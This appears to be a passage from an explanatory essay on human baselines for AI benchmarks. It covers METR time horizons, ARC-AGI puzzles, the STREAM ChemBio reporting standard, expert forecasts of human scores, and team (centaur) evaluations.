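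Comparing models' success rates with people's is hard, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for doing it because even skilled people often fail at long tasks, so it seems unfair to demand a fixed 50% success rate from models. It proposes measuring the task length at which a model's success rate drops to the human rate.

The result is extremely sensitive to the human data. The title of a follow-up post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives a horizon of about 844,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by this measure would be 35.9 minutes. When two success curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can move the point where they cross very far. The post takes this as a reason to collect better human baselines.

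METR's own measure is much more stable, but its exact values are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that guesses are more common for long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

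The choice of people adds further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour estimate could then become about 5 or 28 hours.

The trend over time is more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The original paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested. If so, the longest tasks would look too short compared with the rest, and growth would look too slow.

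METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities, but they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Limiting or measuring the time people take reveals little about their performance on tasks like these, where they differ mainly in the quality of their judgement.

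### Solvable puzzles and counted actions

ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues gave to 1,729 people, includes only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. This rule guards against broken or impossible puzzles, but a puzzle can meet it and still be hard for most people. If ten people try a puzzle that only 30% of people can solve, there is an 85% chance that at least two of them succeed. The average person would fail 70% of a set made up entirely of such puzzles, even though every puzzle in it would count as "human-solvable".

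ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. It compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people needed, so a system that finishes by trying everything gets less credit than one that works out the rules quickly. Counting actions avoids some of the problems of timing people, since slow and fast typists can solve a game in the same number of actions.

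The comparison still depends on which people set the standard. If five players finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 45 and 80 actions, a system that takes 30 matches the median player, uses 25% fewer actions than the average of 40, and uses 50% more than the best player. Players who give up have no final count, so averaging only those who finish would make people look more efficient than they are, as METR's times do.

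## Reporting results without a human baseline

Researchers without a human baseline can still explain why they don't have one and give readers something else to compare a model's score with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out how to do this in model reports, where AI developers describe how they tested a new model. The standard applies to benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

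### What STREAM requires

The standard has 28 criteria. A report earns partial credit for a criterion by meeting a minimum and full credit by giving more detail. Five of the criteria concern baselines:

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline: participants | Number and qualifications | How researchers recruited them |
| Human baseline: results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences from the AI test |
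| Human baseline: conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Participants' motivation and the time they spent on a typical question |
| No human baseline: reason | Why there is no comparison | Supporting details, such as a rough cost |
| No human baseline: alternative | Another way to interpret the score | Why it is suitable and how uncertain it is |

The details of a human baseline must appear in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's original paper already contains them.

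According to the standard, most good reasons for omitting a human baseline will probably fall into two groups. A human test may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, for example if participants would have to make a banned substance. Or it may be uninformative, because the items are trivially easy for people or because weaker models have already scored far above experts. However, researchers can only know that models outscore experts if someone has already tested experts.

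*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) comes close to meeting the cost criterion, although it is not about chemistry or biology. It presents a benchmark of 110 tasks in which AI agents gather information and organise it into documents. The paper reports no controlled human baseline but estimates what one would have cost. It infers from editing logs that each task takes about three hours of human work, so one attempt at each, at $15 an hour, would cost $4,950 before platform fees. Readers can use this estimate to judge the decision to omit a baseline, and to work out that a random sample of 30 tasks would have cost only $1,350.

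### Three developers' model reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped to write the standard, compared it with the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All three developers had used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic reported experts' scores on it, but Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether it was as good as a virologist.

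Reed and colleagues looked up published expert scores for the six tests in Google DeepMind's comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This is much more striking than a modest gain over the previous model, and finding it required no new human test. However, the virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test, in which they had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only one.

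This check covers only three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard, so it can't show what developers report now. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were unusually open about this kind of testing, so other developers may well have reported less.

### Experts' forecasts of human scores

Researchers can ask experts to predict how people would score instead of testing them. Examiners often set pass marks this way, using the Angoff method. As *Insights into the Angoff method* explains, each judge estimates the proportion of minimally competent examinees who would get each question right. Suppose one judge estimates 90%, 60% and 30% for three questions, and another estimates 80%, 70% and 50%. Their estimates add up to expected scores of 1.8 and 2.0 out of 3, so the pass mark is the average, 1.9, or 63%. Benchmark developers could ask judges for the same estimates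 about typical specialists.

Expert forecasts of human performance are cheap. *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025) describes three professors who predicted students' success on 112 true-or-false questions about machine learning. They averaged two and a quarter hours each, so at $100 an hour their forecasts would cost $675. One declined to judge 22 questions for lack of specific knowledge, so specialisation is still a problem with forecasts.

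Experts aren't very good at predicting which questions people will find hard. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten faculty members' estimates correlated at 0.44 with the questions' actual difficulty, explaining about 19% of the variation. Five language models' estimates correlated at 0.55, explaining about 30%, but the study did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

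*Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, a study of a British exam for doctors, is more pessimistic, citing research suggesting that judges' estimates are close to random when they have no data on how examinees performed. Judges who see such data may rely on it instead of their own judgement. According to *Insights into the Angoff method*, discussion brought judges' estimates closer to one another but not to examinees' real success rates.

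A forecast of the average score can be more accurate than forecasts for single questions. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* reports that judges' estimates were off by an average of 14 percentage points per question. If such errors were independent, the error in the average over a 90-question test would be only about 2 points. But if every judge overestimates examinees' scores by 10 points, the forecast will be 10 points too high however many questions or judges there are.

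Testing a few people would reveal this kind of error. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts estimated how long each task would take, and other experts then carried out 96 of them. The estimates for those 96 tasks averaged 1.70 hours and the actual times 1.37, an overestimate of 24%. The paper reports 33%, apparently because it used the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours. Scaling that estimate by the ratio of actual to estimated time on the 96 tasks gives about 1.47 hours, a more credible figure for the full set.

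A forecast supports a claim such as "specialists expect their colleagues to average about 60%". It is also a reasonable way to plan a human test. Mercor's forecast of 30% for junior accountants, for example, was only seven points below its panel's average. But a forecast can't show that a model beats specialists or give the model a percentile, because it contains no measured scores and usually no estimate of their spread.

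Experts can also judge how concerning a score would be without predicting how people would score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented example in which eight biosecurity experts use a Delphi process, revising their judgements over several rounds. They agree that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and a higher score highly concerning. Such thresholds can guide decisions about safety measures, but a model that exceeds them is not necessarily better than an expert.

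### Ratings of how hard the questions are

Rating difficulty is easier than forecasting a score, but the result is harder to interpret. A question that experts rate 3 out of 5 might have a human success rate of 40% or 80%.

A benchmark can look harder when a language model rates its questions instead of human experts. Minami and colleagues had both researchers and a version of GPT-5 rate their quantum science questions. The human experts put most of the questions at level 2 or 3, while the model spread its ratings about evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4. It also rated the questions as requiring more training than the experts did. Anyone who saw only the model's ratings would be too impressed by a high score.

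Even accurate difficulty ratings may not apply to models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares people and models on French trivia questions at three levels. Overall, models' accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones, as expected. The researchers then gave five French speakers questions from the six topics that models found easiest and the six they found hardest. People's scores fell gradually as the level rose, but models scored close to chance on the topics they found hardest, even on beginner questions.

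Five people are too few for a precise human score, but the pattern is a good reason to be careful with labels such as "expert level". Difficulty ratings can support the claim that specialists consider a set of questions hard for people. They don't show that a model answering those questions has a specialist's knowledge, since it may fail easier questions on the same subject.

### Scores of earlier models

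Most benchmark papers report several models' scores, which are enough to show that one model outperforms another on the same test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts a comparison with another model as a reference point for models that are not among the most advanced. A small developer can therefore show that its model is less capable than one already in use, without paying for a panel of biologists.

For the most advanced models, the standard warns of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each comparison looks reassuring while absolute ability rises. Suppose experts would average 52% on a test, and four successive models score 40%, 46%, 51% and 57%. Each report after the first describes a gain of five or six points, but without a human baseline, the fourth doesn't show that its model has overtaken the experts.

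Comparing a model with earlier ones can also hide progress if the test is too easy. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test in the format with one correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 later scored 44% and o1 35% in the harder format. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

*BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' results to predict how long people would take on a task. It estimates each task's difficulty from models' successes and failures, then calibrates this scale with known human times, so it can estimate human times for a new benchmark without a new human study. The prediction still relies on older human data and assumes that the same relationship between estimated difficulty and human time holds for the new tasks. That assumption is questionable for exam questions, where difficulty for models and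 for people is often only weakly related. A predicted time also doesn't show how many people would get the answer right.

### Questions that people can't write or check

Some researchers think human baselines, and even human answer keys, will become less useful as models improve. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, verify reference answers, assess complete solutions, or tell a difficult question from an ambiguous one. Any one of these problems could make ordinary benchmarks ineffective.

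Recent progress in mathematics supports their concern. They report that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31.3% of FrontierMath's hardest problems by December 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 98%, so a benchmark whose problems can take experts days now does little to distinguish the strongest models.

Marro and colleagues propose having models test one another. One model writes a question and an answer, and the others look for mistakes in both. If the question passes this check, another model answers it, and the model that wrote the question tries to find a specific error in that answer. A panel of models votes on whether the alleged error is real, and people decide only when the panel disagrees. The idea is that a mathematician who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check one alleged mistake in it.

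The researchers tried this with eight models, which wrote 352 mathematics questions and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions. The human work took about 90 hours. The resulting rankings correlated with the models' results on three mathematics contests at 0.82 to 0.85, so they seem to measure mathematical ability.

The experiment didn't test the method on questions beyond human understanding. The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates and could use any tools, including language models. To imitate judges who understand less than the systems they assess, the researchers used weak models such as GPT-3.5, whose decisions produced almost the same rankings. This result is encouraging, but a wrong answer can still survive if every critic misses the error. The method also suits mathematics and programming better than subjects where mistakes are hard to demonstrate.

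Its scores can't replace a human baseline, either. It uses the Rasch formula for a model's chance of success, but estimates question difficulties only from models' answers. The top model would have the same place on this scale whether it was better than every mathematician or worse than most of them.

### Large tasks and individual experts

Difficult benchmarks increasingly require the work of many specialists. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that experts may disagree about the correct answers to questions at the edge of their field, so several must deliberate to produce a defensible answer key. For *ASI-Bench* (2026), 21 researchers contributed 60 research projects in 11 fields. The projects went through five rounds of review with more than 1,100 individual assignments, or about 18 per project.

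No individual could do well on all 60 projects, but a specialist might be able to finish one. Building a task includes writing it, checking it and removing ambiguities, so the effort involved is a poor measure of the task's difficulty.

In *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating models on 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, or nearly ten hours per question. Human experts solved over 90% of the questions by the study's fairly generous standard, while the best models solved about half. A human baseline was feasible in this case, and it changed how the models' scores should be interpreted.

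Researchers can measure expert performance even on long tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two people attempt each of their AI research tasks, although the median attempt took 67 hours. A human score is uninformative only when no specialist can make progress on an item, because every participant will then score zero.

### Measuring people and AI as a team

Another objection is that human baselines measure the wrong thing. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They argue that testing AI alone directs research towards replacing people, while testing people and AI together would reward systems that are helpful and easy to understand. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab said in mid-2026 that it was still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

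Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They cite evidence that the most accurate model is not always the best teammate, because people may struggle to predict when a complex system will be wrong. A test of people working with an AI could also measure whether they learn from it and know when to overrule it.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone for quick screening, and use simulated users for early work on collaboration and real participants for systems close to release. They accept that human studies are slow, expensive and noisy, and that simulated users probably show too little of real people's biases and fatigue.

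The proposed first study would use real programming problems from open-source projects. Participants would work alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works separately and hands over its results. The AI would also work alone. The researchers would record how many problems each group solved and how long it took. Participants would also take a test without AI before and after the session to show whether they had learned anything.

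Measuring how much AI improves human performance requires a human-only group. Suppose lawyers with an AI system answer 80% of questions correctly. If lawyers alone score 75%, the AI has added 5 points, and if they score 50%, it has added 30. If the AI alone scores 85%, the lawyers have made its answers worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers define "uplift" in different ways, but a broad definition is any increase in human performance from access to AI.

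Team studies can therefore need more people than a human baseline does. With a standard deviation of 15 points, about 35 people are enough to estimate one group's average to within 5 points. Estimating the difference between two separate groups equally precisely takes about 70 people in each, because both averages are uncertain:

n = 2 × (1.96σ / E)²

Kulveit and colleagues mention designs in which each person works under several conditions, which removes much of the variation among people. If people's scores with and without AI correlate at 0.8, fewer than 20 people could be enough. They would need different questions in each condition so that they couldn't rely on remembered answers.

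### Claims that require measured experts

Even if team studies become common, a claim that a model has reached or passed expert level will still require measuring experts' performance. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that the model exceeded all expert scores on its fixed-question biology tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) states that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts in some areas of chemistry and biology. Both organisations had experts' scores to compare with the models' scores, and forecasts or earlier models' results would not have supported either conclusion.

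A claim of superhuman performance can be wrong even when human performance has been measured. In *HUME*, models scored outside the uncertainty range of the human scores on 14 of 26 task-language combinations, often where the human annotators disagreed with one another. The models may have learned the quirks of the official labels, as with SuperGLUE's flawed answer keys. Before calling a model superhuman, researchers should therefore check how well people agree on the answers, as well as how many they get right.
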